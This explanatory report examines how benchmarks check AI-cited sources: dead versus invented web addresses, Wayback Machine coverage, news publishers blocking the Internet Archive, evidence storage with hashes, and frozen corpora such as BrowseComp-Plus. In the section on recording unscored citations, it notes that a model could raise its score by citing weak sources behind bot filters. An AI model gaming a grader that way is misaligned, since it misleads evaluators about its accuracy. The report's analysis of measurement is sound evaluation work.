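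Software found current answers to 798 questions for $49.53, or about six cents each, according to the author response in the peer review of *When Benchmarks Age*. At that rate, searching for all 1,000 answers would cost around $62. People could then check every question where the search result differs from the gold answer, and a random sample of the rest, because a search that relies on an old page will match an outdated answer.

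## Can a grader tell a dead page from an invented citation?

When a benchmark's own link fails, the owner at least knows that an annotator once opened the page. Some tests score the sources that a model cites, and it's possible that nobody has ever seen those pages. Suppose a model says that Velmouth has three lighthouses and cites an address on the port authority's website, but the grader's request fails. The port may have deleted the page, its server may be blocking automated requests, or the model may have made up a plausible address. The grader gets an error in all three cases, though only the last is a fabrication.

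Early chatbots invented most of their sources, so a grader who couldn't find one had less reason to doubt that it was invented. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked ChatGPT 160 farming questions and found that 385 of the 450 references it gave, or 86%, did not exist. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the checking procedure is still sound. People searched for each source by its title, then judged separately whether the web address worked and whether the source supported the claim. A real Wikipedia article with a wrong address therefore still counted as real.

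Systems that search the web before answering cite mostly real pages, so a failed address is now harder to interpret.

### Searching an archive for the address

Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch tried to separate dead addresses from invented ones in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026). Their program requests each address while identifying itself as an ordinary browser. It sets aside any address that returns a 403 (access refused) and counts every other error code, failed connection or timeout as a failure. It then checks each failed address for a snapshot from any date in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. The program labels an address "stale" if it finds a snapshot, meaning that the page once existed, and "hallucinated" if it finds none.

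The team applied this to ten systems' answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses failed, and the program classed 3.0% to 13.3% as invented. (The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses for this part, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number may cover all 23 systems in DRBench, 13 of which the team left out.)

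OpenAI's deep research system searches many times and then writes a long report. Of the addresses it cited, 10.1% failed but only 3.5% were invented. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the system retrieves real pages from a partly outdated index. That is plausible, but another team had collected the answers earlier, so some pages may have disappeared after the system cited them.

The program classed every failed address from four other OpenAI systems, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with search, as invented and none as stale. These four systems gave 1,421 addresses, of which about 109 failed. The absence of stale addresses is suspicious because at least 0.8% of addresses were stale for each of the other six systems, and at that rate the four should have had about 11 between them.

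They may have written most of these addresses from memory. But the team's software extracted the addresses from running text, and OpenAI's search tool can add a tracking tag to the end of an address. If the archive saved the page under the address without the tag, a lookup that includes the tag could miss it. The paper doesn't mention removing such tags.

Small extraction errors can make many real citations look fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the study, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces made it join identifiers to the text that followed. It then reported that the resulting identifiers didn't exist. When İlter reread the references from the papers' source files, only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%)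 were fabricated. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first version was among them.

Rao and colleagues also tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, on questions from ExpertQA. Of 168,021 addresses, 8.2% failed, with rates ranging from 4.2% for Gemini to 9.4% for Claude. The addresses came from the lists of search results and sources that the companies' software returns, so the models almost certainly did not invent them. The rates therefore show roughly how many failures to expect from search results alone. Eight of the ten DRBench systems had failure rates in the same range, so a failure rate alone is very weak evidence that a system invents citations.

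Even these rates depend on how the team counted Reddit addresses. Reddit limits automated requests, and GPT-5.1's list contained 15,273 Reddit addresses. After spot checks, the team counted all of them as working, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5%. Counting them as failures would have raised it to 26.7%.

### Is the invented share a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues call their estimates of the share of citations that are invented "conservative lower bounds", partly because the Wayback Machine is incomplete. But an incomplete archive raises these estimates, because a real page that nobody archived looks invented once it disappears. Rao and colleagues concede this in the same footnote.

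Suppose a system cites 1,000 addresses, of which 30 are invented and 40 led to real pages that have since died. If the archive holds 80% of the dead pages, it is missing eight of them, and the program counts 38 addresses as invented. If it holds only half, it is missing 20, and the count is 50. In general, with i invented addresses, r real but dead ones, and an archive that holds a share c of the dead pages, the program reports

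i + (1 − c)r.

The same reasoning can correct the published figures if we assume a value for c. OpenAI's deep research system had snapshots for 6.6% of its addresses. If those are 80% of its real dead pages, then 8.25% of its addresses were real but dead, which leaves about 1.9% as invented. The last column below, which is not in the paper, repeats this calculation for other systems.

| System | Failed | Snapshot found | No snapshot ("invented") | Invented, if the archive holds 80% of dead pages |
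|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% |

The correction nearly halves the figure for OpenAI's system. If the archive held only 65% of the dead pages, that system might not have invented any addresses. The result for Gemini's deep research system is much less sensitive to gaps in the archive, which would have to be missing more than 70% of the dead pages to explain all of that system's failures. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Gemini's system invented more addresses than OpenAI's, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

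A working page can also look invented if the site is limiting requests. In the browser audit described earlier, 99% of the addresses that had returned a 429 (too many requests) opened normally. The main survey counts a 429 as a failure, except on Reddit, so it could count a working page without a snapshot as invented.

Other errors lower the number. An invented address on a site that returns a success code for every address looks like a working link. If invented citations were spread over sites like the ones Zhang tested, 13.1% of them would go unnoticed, so the 30 visible ones in the example would imply a total of 34 or 35. That is still below the 38 that the program reports with 80% coverage, so 38 would not be a lower bound.

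Refusals could change that conclusion. In the audit, only 16% of the addresses that had returned a 403 displayed the page. Nearly all the others led to a paywall or bot filter, which shows that the site works but not that the page exists. A publisher's server may well refuse a robot before checking whether the address is real. If another fifth of the invented addresses were on such sites, the true total would be about 45. The program's 38 would then be too low, and the 50 it reports with half coverage would still be too high.

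So the estimated share of invented citations has errors in both directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. İlter called the 17.0% a lower bound but has since withdrawn that claim.

### Models that check their own links

A system can avoid some of this trouble by testing its links before it answers. Rao and colleagues released a small program called urlhealth and gave it to the three newer models for 435 ExpertQA questions, letting them check and replace their links over several rounds. The program labels a link live if the address returns a 200, dead if the address returns a 404 but has a snapshot, and probably hallucinated if it returns a 404 and has no snapshot. It labels everything else "unknown".

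| Model | Failing before | Failing after | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is surely real, but the final failure rates are too low because they count none of the unknown addresses as failures. In the audit, between 8.5% and 13.5% of each model's unknown addresses were dead. If the same shares apply here, the final failure rates are about 1.5% to 3%. The paper's table of outcomes also lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead or probably hallucinated, perhaps because the table includes links that the model later replaced.

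The model has to make good use of the tool. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, ran the checks but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. Its final answers still had a 7.5% failure rate.

A "live" label also doesn't mean that a reader would find the source. Zhang requested older ExpertQA sources, and 23% of the pages that returned a success code lacked their main content. The tool doesn't check the page's content, so a model can also pass by replacing a dead but relevant article with a working page unrelated to the claim.

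### When the link works

*Verified Misguidance* (May 2026) tests whether cited pages support the claims. Its dataset, CITETRACE, contains answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers collected the answers in March and April 2026 from ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried to download every cited page and used a language model to compare the page's text with the sentence that cited it.

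Of the 761,495 citations the judge could score, 30.6% failed. Most failed because the judge found no support for the claim on the page, and the rest because it found only loosely related material. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. By this measure, unsupported claims are a much bigger problem than invented addresses.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. It agreed well with people on a sample of 200 citations, but some of its verdicts are too strict. GPT-5 cited a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 survived. The page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%. The paper still presents this as a fabricated citation because the percentage isn't on the page.

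A dead page can prevent the judge from scoring a suitable source. Asked which parts of the United States might get a better climate, GPT-5 cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a 2023 federal report. The government had taken down the report's website in June 2025, so the request failed. The researchers recorded the citation as "unevaluable" and noted that the source would have earned the top score for suitability. They suggest that GPT-5 remembered the address from its training data, but an outdated search index seems more likely because the address carried OpenAI's tracking tag.

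The paper calls such cases "phantom citations" and reports rates from 2.1% to 15.5%, with both Google models above 14%. In one place it attributes them to link rot, and in another it says the addresses were never reachable. Its list of download failures includes 68,787 empty responses, 5,130 menu or login pages, and 2,009 failed domain lookups. These add up to 75,926, exactly the number of phantom citations. Most phantom citations are therefore probably empty responses, which can come from a dead page, a blocked one, or one that needs a full browser. The high rates for Google's models shouldn't be taken as evidence that those models invent sources.

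The researchers released CITETRACE as a static dataset, so anyone can recalculate the results without asking the models again. It includes the answers, addresses, cited sentences and verdicts, but not the text of the pages, because the team could not review the terms of use for 231,105 addresses. Once a page changes or disappears, nobody can use the dataset to check whether the judge read it correctly. The main table also leaves out every citation without a score, including the one to the climate report.

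### How to record "cannot be determined"

A grader should record three things separately for each citation. The first is what happened when the grader requested the page, with the date and the kind of software used. The second is any evidence that the page ever existed. The third is whether the page's text supports the claim, with "not read" as an allowed answer. With a single pass or fail, the climate report and a made-up address would get the same result.

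İlter counts a reference as "not found" only if every lookup finished and none produced a match. If any lookup failed, an unmatched reference is "not checked". Even a "not found" result is only a reason to look further, because most of those references turned out to be real when İlter examined them by hand. İlter reports a fabrication rate of 0.14%, which would rise to 0.19% if the four references that remained unresolved were all fabricated.

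The same approach works for scores with far more missing data. The failure rate is lowest if every unscored citation was good and highest if every one was bad. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts in *Verified Misguidance*.

| Model | Citations | Scored | Failed, of those scored | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 160,217 | 81% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 29.5% |
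| GPT-5 mini | 76,713 | 72% | 44.9% | 32.1% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 189,166 | 41% | 33.1% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

If the judge's verdicts are right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower failure rate than GPT-5 mini, whatever the unread pages contained. Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be ranked against either with the same certainty, because the judge scored only two fifths of its citations. The extremes are unlikely, but the middle column alone doesn't show how much less is known about Gemini. Publishing the share of unread citations also removes an incentive to game the score. If a grader silently drops those citations, a model can improve its score by citing weak sources behind bot filters.

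A system's own search records are often the best evidence that an address is real. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the search results each chatbot received. If a cited address appears in the results a chatbot received, the model didn't invent it, even if the page is now dead and no archive has a copy. An address missing from the results may have come from the model's memory, which makes invention more likely but doesn't prove it. Outside graders seldom get these records, but the companies that run the chatbots have them, and a benchmark's organisers could require them with each submission.

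## How well do web archives preserve the evidence?

A chatbot's search records can show that a page existed, but they may contain only a snippet of its text. To read the whole page, a checker needs a copy, and for most pages that have disappeared, the only copies are in public web archives.

### Saving a page and finding it again

Archives get most of their copies from crawlers, programs that automatically visit and download pages. Crawlers save pages without anyone requesting them, but there is no guarantee that a page will be saved on a particular day. With on-demand capture, such as Save Page Now on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a person submits an address and the archive saves the page right away. Save Page Now saves only the page submitted, as *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026) points out, so an annotator who relied on the second page of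 an article has to submit that page too.

Many archives store their copies in a format called WARC, which records each address with the time of the request and the server's response. The archive's software displays an old page by sending those stored responses to the visitor's browser, a process archivists call replay.

Memento, published in 2013, is a set of rules that lets software search archives by date. A program sends the original address and a date, and the archive returns the snapshot closest to that date. The program can also request a list of every snapshot of the address, with dates. Many archives follow these rules, so a single search can cover all of them.

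Suppose an annotator read the Port of Velmouth's page on March 12, 2024, and the archives have snapshots from November 3, 2023 and August 20, 2024. A Memento search returns the November snapshot, which is 130 days away from the right date, while the August one is 161 days away. If both snapshots give four lighthouses, the annotator very probably saw four. If the November snapshot gives four and the August one gives three, the archives can't settle which number was on the page in March. (Jones and colleagues used the same reasoning on a million references, and only about 30% had matching snapshots on both sides.)

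Crawlers seldom happen to arrive in the right week. If an archive saves a page every T days, and T is at least 28, the chance that a given date falls within 14 days of a snapshot is

28 / T.

The figure is about 31% for a page saved every three months and under 8% for one saved once a year. An annotator who submits the page to an archive while writing the question gets a snapshot from the same day.

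### How many dead pages have a snapshot?

The best recent figures come from the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), in which Sawood Alam, the Wayback Machine's research lead, looked up the 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study.

| | Has a snapshot | No snapshot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still online | 56% | 18% | 74% |
| Dead | 16% | 10% | 26% |

The Wayback Machine had snapshots of about 62% of the dead pages (16 out of 26). The post's summary gives the figure as "roughly 15%", and the Archive's help page, *Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*, repeats the mistake. The 15% seems to be the share of all pages from 2013 that were both dead and archived. The Wayback Machine had snapshots of 38% of the dead pages from 2013.

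The 62% is higher partly because the Archive has imported recent years of Common Crawl, the collection from which Pew drew much of its sample. Nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of that sample therefore have a snapshot. Alam found much better coverage among 88,000 outside links from *New York Times* articles published in 2013. Of these links, 40% were dead, but only about 2% were both dead and missing from the archive. That result surely overstates the archive's coverage, as Alam concedes, because the articles came from the Wayback Machine, and a crawler that saved an article is more likely to have saved the pages it links to.

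These figures affect the estimates of invented citations, because the earlier correction assumed that the Wayback Machine holds 80% of the real pages that have died. For OpenAI's deep research system, 6.6% of addresses were dead but had snapshots. If those were only 62% of its real dead pages, then 10.6% of its addresses would be real but dead, yet only 10.1% failed. Either the system invented no addresses, or the archive covers the pages it cites better than it covers Pew's. The second is quite likely, since search engines and crawlers both tend to find pages that many other sites link to. Even so, the archive lookup can establish little about a system with so few unexplained failures.

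62% is too high an estimate for somebody checking a particular claim. Alam relied on status codes without reading the pages, and counted a page as archived if it had a snapshot from any date, even though a snapshot from 2016 doesn't help with a sentence added in 2022.

The 18% in the table's first row is the most useful number for a benchmark's owner, because those pages have no snapshot but are still online and can be saved. An owner with 1,000 source links could look them all up in web archives in an afternoon and submit any that are missing. The new snapshots would show the pages as they are now, which is good enough for pages that haven't changed since the annotators saw them.

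### Snapshots that don't contain the answer

A page that displays properly in a browser can come out blank in an archive. Many websites first send an almost empty page with scripts that then request the content. If a port's website loads its table of lighthouses this way and the crawler misses the table, the snapshot will have a heading and an empty box. Crawlers that run a full browser avoid much of this, but they are slower and need more storage.

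Paywalls cause a similar problem. The crawler may receive only the opening paragraph and a subscription prompt, with the status code for success, and the archive saves that. Alam lists script-heavy pages, bot filters, logins and paywalls among the reasons the Wayback Machine can't save everything. A list of snapshots doesn't show which ones are affected, so the annotator should open each snapshot right after making it and look for the sentence that supports the answer, while the original is still available.

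Some people can't open the snapshots. According to *Salon's closure*, the monitoring group GreatFire recorded interference with the Wayback Machine in mainland China from 2012 on, and found the site blocked in its latest conclusive test, on November 7, 2026. A cyberattack also took the Wayback Machine offline for several days in October 2024.

Rate limits are another obstacle for automated graders. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, writes in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the service is "built for human readers" and limits how fast anyone can request pages. In February 2026, a reader of the technology blog complained of being locked out for 15 minutes after opening two articles. That is a single anonymous complaint, but the limits are meant to slow down programs like a grader that opens several thousand snapshots on every run.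 A benchmark's owner should download the snapshots once and have the grader read the local copies.

### How courts and law journals keep their sources

The law reviews that did so badly in the 2013 survey now have a tool made for the purpose. *Perma* ended with a proposal for an archive that libraries would run together, and Harvard's law library developed it with other university law libraries as Perma.cc. An author enters an address, and Perma.cc saves the page and returns a short permanent link. The author then prints that link in the footnote beside the original address. Libraries look after the copies because they have a better record of lasting for centuries than web companies do. (The Perma.cc website still advertises the figure of 70% for broken links in law journals, which is too high for the reasons given earlier.)

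Some publishers tag their web pages to request that archives not keep a copy. Perma.cc saves these pages anyway, but only the author's account, the author's organisation and the sponsoring library can open the saved copy. The *New York Times* has used such a tag, so a journal's readers can't use Perma.cc to check a footnote that cites a tagged *Times* page, though the journal's editors can.

In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court planned to print the web pages cited in its opinions and put the printouts in its case files, which people could consult only in Washington, according to a Library of Congress (2014) blog post. Price (2017) reported in *New Service Works to Improve Link Rot Problem For U.S. Supreme Court* that the law library at the University of California, Berkeley, was hosting a service that took a snapshot of each cited page as soon as the Court issued an opinion. The Court now posts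 PDF copies itself, though it commits only to making "an attempt".

Both the Berkeley service and the Court may save a web page on a different date from the one cited in the opinion. The footnote gives the date someone at the Court visited the page, which may be months before the opinion comes out. Berkeley takes its snapshots just after the opinion, and a 2020 version of the U.S. Supreme Court's page warns that the date of a PDF may not match the date in the footnote. If the website changed its text in between, the saved copy is the wrong version. Benchmark builders would have the same problem if they archived all their sources in the week of release instead of having each annotator archive their own while writing the question.

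Since 2008, librarians at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, have saved PDFs of web pages cited in its opinions, according to the court's *Court of Appeals Moves to Preserve Citations to Online Resources* (2015). Few lawyers knew where to find the files, so in January 2016 the court began adding them to the public docket of each case. Two other appeals courts already did this. By the end of 2015 the librarians had identified 643 opinions that cited web sources, some with as many as 30 links. They did not save audio or video, partly because of the storage required.

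Nobody seems to have measured how well these efforts work. The Ninth Circuit counted opinions that cited web pages but didn't report how many of those pages its librarians managed to save. In a blog post about impeachment trial filings, Perma.cc noted that 77% of the more than 1,000 court briefs with its links since 2013 came from the three years before the post. That is good evidence that lawyers use the service, but it doesn't show how many saved pages are complete. The obvious test would be to repeat the 2013 survey with the saved copies. Research assistants would compare each footnote with its PDF and count how many PDFs show the cited material.

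### What to store with each question

A link to a snapshot is a poor replacement for the original link because the archive may itself close. Robust Links, a convention from some of the researchers behind Memento, therefore adds the original address, the date, and the address of a snapshot to a citation. Readers can open the snapshot if the original page disappears. If the archive closes too, the original address and date are enough to search for a copy in other archives through Memento. A short archive link printed alone doesn't allow this search because it doesn't show the original address.

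For a benchmark it makes sense to add the supporting passage and a hash. The record for the Velmouth question might look like this.

| What to store | Velmouth example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Original address | The port authority's page on navigation | Allows a search of any archive |
| Date and time of reading | March 12, 2024, 14:05 UTC | Identifies the right version |
| Snapshots | One in the Wayback Machine, one in Perma.cc | One remains if the other disappears |
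| Supporting passage | "The port operates four lighthouses." | Shows which words the annotator relied on |
| Hash of the saved file | A code of 64 characters | Reveals whether anyone has altered the file |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same code.

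Suppose the benchmark's owner keeps a copy of the port's page on a private server. In a 2027 dispute, a critic could suspect the owner of editing the copy to fit the gold answer. *Salon's closure* notes that other people can't confirm that a private copy is unaltered. But if the owner published the file's hash with the benchmark in 2024, the critic can hash the file and compare the two. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that it was genuine to begin with, which is one reason to have a second copy in an archive the owner doesn't control.

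A hash of a live page is nearly useless for detecting content drift, because it changes even when only the year in the footer does, and it doesn't show how large the change was. Hashes of replayed pages also cause false alarms, because archives usually rewrite the page's links and add a banner. The owner should calculate the hash from the stored WARC or PDF file. Searching the live page for the stored passage is a better way to check whether the page still supports the answer.

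For AVeriTeC, a 2023 fact-checking dataset, Michael Schlichtkrull, Zhijiang Guo and Andreas Vlachos collected 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them from the web. Each answer has fields for the source's address and for a copy in the Wayback Machine. This preserves the evidence much better than SimpleQA does, which gives only addresses, though all the copies depend on one archive. Some answers are in the annotator's own words, so a checker who opens the copy still has to work out which sentence the annotator relied on. The dataset includes a copy of the web page where a claim first appeared, often a social media post, only where one was possible.

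ExpertQA kept the evidence passages. Without them, Zhang could not have tested in 2026 whether each page had supported its claim in 2023, and would have known only which links still worked. The fact-checking dataset made with *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* has a single web address per claim. If one of those pages has changed, nobody can run the same test on it unless an archive has the earlier version.

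Copyright is the main obstacle to storing everything. An article's copyright owner can object if a benchmark distributes the full text. CITETRACE withheld the text of its pages for a related reason, the websites' terms of use. Copyright covers an article's wording but not its facts, so publishing the answer with one quoted sentence carries much less legal risk. The law on longer extracts differs between countries.

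A reasonable compromise is to publish the passage, the date, the snapshot links and the hash, and to keep the full copy private for auditors. This resembles Perma.cc's locked records. It works only as long as whoever holds the private copies exists and answers requests, so a university library would be a better holder than a research team that may break up in two years.

### Why news publishers are blocking the Wayback Machine

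These plans all assume that archives can save the pages, but many news publishers have been trying to stop them since 2025. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news industry, first reported this in January 2026, after checking the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites. A robots.txt file lists the crawlers a publisher wants to keep out. It is only a request, but reputable organisations usually honour it. Of the sites checked, 241 listed at least one crawler that the reporters associated with the Internet Archive.

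Most of those sites belonged to USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States. The January report, quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, put the company's share at 87%, while Nieman Lab's later report gives about 80%. The higher figure fits the other numbers better, because Gannett sites made up 18% of the 1,167, or about 210, and 210 is 87% of 241. That would mean every Gannett site on the list had the block, so the January total mostly reflects one company's decision.

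In May, Deck and Tameez (2026) updated the count to 382 sites in ten countries, including 342 local outlets, in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*. The owners included five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing.

Some of the increase from 241 to 382 comes from broader counting rather than new blocking. Between the two counts, Deck and Tameez added another crawler, Heritrix, to their list and checked some sites that weren't in the original database. Their list also includes a crawler name that, according to Graham, the Wayback Machine doesn't use. They kept it because publishers block that name in the belief that it belongs to the Archive. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites an analysis in which 23 major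 news sites blocked "ia_archiverbot", another name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. These counts are a good guide to what publishers want, but they overstate how many sites the Archive can no longer save.

Some publishers have gone further than a robots.txt file, and their methods affect access to old articles differently. The *New York Times* told Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, meaning its servers refuse their requests. This stops new snapshots but doesn't remove old ones. *The Guardian* lets the crawler in but has had its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's address search and API. For the *Des Moines Register*, a Gannett paper, the Wayback Machine shows a message that the address "has been excluded", and a checker can't open the old snapshots either.

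The filtering also undermines the previous section's test for invented citations. Software that looks up a dead *Guardian* link may find no snapshot and label the address as invented, even if the Archive has a copy in storage.

The publishers' reason is their fear that AI companies turned away from their websites will collect their articles from the Wayback Machine instead. A *Times* spokesperson said the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at *The Guardian*, found from the paper's logs that the Archive's crawler visited often. But he doesn't regard the Archive as an enemy, and told Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) that it tends "to be good citizens". Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, called the Wayback Machine an amazing resource but worried that its contents would reach the big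 AI companies and many smaller ones. Several of these publishers also have money at stake, since MediaNews Group, Tribune Publishing and the *Times* are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement.

Graham calls the concerns "understandable, but unfounded". The Archive limits the speed of requests, filters traffic and watches for new patterns of scraping. Graham told Deck and Tameez that it has also made bulk downloads harder and works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor bots. Its terms allow only scholarship and research. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine.

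That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that copies a *Guardian* article from the Wayback Machine sends its request to the Archive's servers and leaves no trace in *The Guardian*'s logs. Publishers would have little direct evidence whether or not this was happening. The Archive is in a much better position to know, and its history gives publishers some grounds for worry. According to passages from Nieman Lab's first report, quoted by a reader commenting on Graham's article, the Archive's robots.txt file in January 2026 welcomed all crawlers with the words "Please crawl our files". Somebody had also once scraped the Archive so heavily that it twice blocked the machines involved. Graham said those responsible later apologised and made a donation. The quoted passages don't show that news articles were the target.

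Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, makes a better argument against the blocks when he says they won't achieve their aim. AI companies have other ways to get the articles, while future historians may not. He also expects the historical record to become biased, with the *New York Times* and *The Guardian* missing and content farms well preserved. The evidence behind benchmarks would become biased in the same way. If an auditor can recover an old copy of a spam site but not of a newspaper, the questions with the best sources are the hardest to check.

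Publishers keep their own archives, but they can alter those copies. Fortune (2026) notes that outside copies make it possible to hold an outlet to account for revising a story after publication. Most changed articles in the study by Tsoukaladelis and colleagues carried no notice, so a benchmark's owner shouldn't rely on the publisher's version alone. Publishers also seem to find their own archives incomplete. Graham recalls that a senior researcher at the *Times* found *Times* material in the Wayback Machine that was missing from the paper's own files.

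More than 200 journalists had signed a petition supporting the Archive by May. The Archive says it is talking to many publishers, but there is no sign of a general settlement as of early December 2026. Nieman Lab's count from May seems to be the latest.

### When the evidence is in a local newspaper

Local papers are often the only source for the kind of fact used in difficult factuality benchmarks, such as who won a town's mayoral election in 2019 or when a bridge reopened. If the page disappears, a search may find no other source. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering a part of New York State with few surviving newspapers, wrote in the journalists' petition that the work depends heavily on archived articles from outlets that have closed.

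The closure of the online magazine Salon in November 2026 shows how much an archive can preserve if it has always had access. The Wayback Machine had been saving Salon's pages for nearly three decades, and a week after the announcement the Internet Archive reported that readers could find more than 250,000 of the magazine's articles there. Nobody knows how long Salon's own website will stay up. If a newspaper that has blocked the Archive since 2025 closes next year, anything it published after the block may be permanently lost.

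For a rough estimate, suppose that 200 questions in a new benchmark each rely on one local news article, and that 16% of the articles disappear within three years, as with the older ExpertQA sources. If the Wayback Machine has 62% of those 32 articles, 12 are lost. If half of the 200 articles are on sites that block the Archive, about 22 are lost, including all 16 of the dead articles on those sites and about six of the other 16. The real number depends on how long local news pages last, which nobody has measured recently.

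Older benchmarks are more likely to have archived copies of their evidence. SimpleQA's annotators finished in 2024, before Gannett added its blocks in 2025 and the *Times* changed its robots.txt file at the end of that year, so crawlers could still have saved those publishers' pages around the time the annotators used them. Any snapshots remain available unless the publisher asks for a full exclusion, as seems to have happened with the *Des Moines Register*. A benchmark owner who depends on such pages should therefore download the copies now.

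Save Page Now is no longer dependable for questions written today, because it can't save some sites that prohibit crawling. An annotator can instead use ArchiveWeb.page, a free browser extension that records pages in the WARC format as the user reads them. It records what the annotator's own browser receives, so blocks on the Archive's crawlers don't affect it. The recording may include personal details if the annotator has logged in to a subscription, and the publisher still holds the copyright, so the file belongs in the private store, with only its hash and the supporting sentence in the published dataset. Archive.today, another public archive, is a risky place for a second copy. It is known for getting around paywalls and ignoring removal requests, but nobody has publicly confirmed who runs it, and Spain blocked it in 2026.

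## What does testing on a frozen copy of the web gain and lose?

An archived copy of a source lets people check a gold answer years later, but it doesn't control what a search agent will find. A search agent is a model that plans and runs its own searches, so it may read dozens of pages that no annotator saw. To repeat an agent's test exactly, researchers have to store everything the agent could search.

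### Why live-search scores don't repeat

Suppose the same agent scores 60% on a live-search test in March and 54% in September. Some pages may have vanished or changed. The search engine may have revised its ranking, moving a useful page from third place to thirtieth, or publishers may have started blocking automated readers. The cause is hard to identify because commercial search services don't reveal how they choose their results, as Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CMASS*.

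Access rules are changing quickly. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) describes websites that restrict direct access to their pages and offer agents a controlled interface instead. *ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of how such obstacles affect tests. In one test, timeouts and blocks on automated readers often caused failures unrelated to the model. In another, broken links and inconsistent search software were enough to make leading models fail at finding cited papers.

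As the *EverydayBench* results suggested, organisers should run the agents they compare at about the same time. That isn't always possible, because a developer may have withdrawn the older agent.

### From Wikipedia copies to BrowseComp-Plus

A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of documents that replaces the live web in a test. Search engine researchers have used fixed collections since experiments at Cranfield, in England, in the 1960s. FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking dataset of about 185,000 claims, came with a copy of Wikipedia from June 2017, and a system had to find the sentences in it that supported or refuted each claim.

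Wikipedia is convenient because anyone may download and share complete copies, but many questions need evidence from elsewhere. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions that are hard to answer and easy to grade. A typical question gives several vague clues that together fit only one person, book or character. A later version limited to a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia has just 232 questions.

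OpenAI published BrowseComp's questions and answers without the addresses of any supporting pages, so Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had to rebuild the evidence for *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and had it search the web for pages that supported every clue. A program downloaded those pages, and 14 university students spent more than 400 hours checking them. The students marked the passage behind each clue and judged whether the passages together answered the whole question. If they didn't, the students searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

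| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | | 1,266 |
| o3 proposed no usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| At least one page could not be downloaded | 137 | 1,005 |
| Failed the human check | 175 | 830 |

The team lost 436 questions, about a third, but that figure is not a rate of link rot. The first 124 dropped out because o3's output was badly formatted or its confidence was too low for it to answer. Among the next 137, o3 had made up some of the addresses, and some pages could not be downloaded. A single failed address was enough to remove a question. If each question had six addresses, which is close to the average in the finished set, and failures were independent, a failure rate of only about 2% per address would remove 12% of the questions, the share the team lost at this step.

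Questions most often failed the human check because neither o3 nor the students could find enough evidence. Vanished pages may explain some of these failures, although BrowseComp was only about four months old. Other questions were faulty. One was about a book whose author supposedly later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. Chen and colleagues also removed 13 questions with unclear or multiple answers and 42 that depended on distances in Google Maps, which a stored page can't supply.

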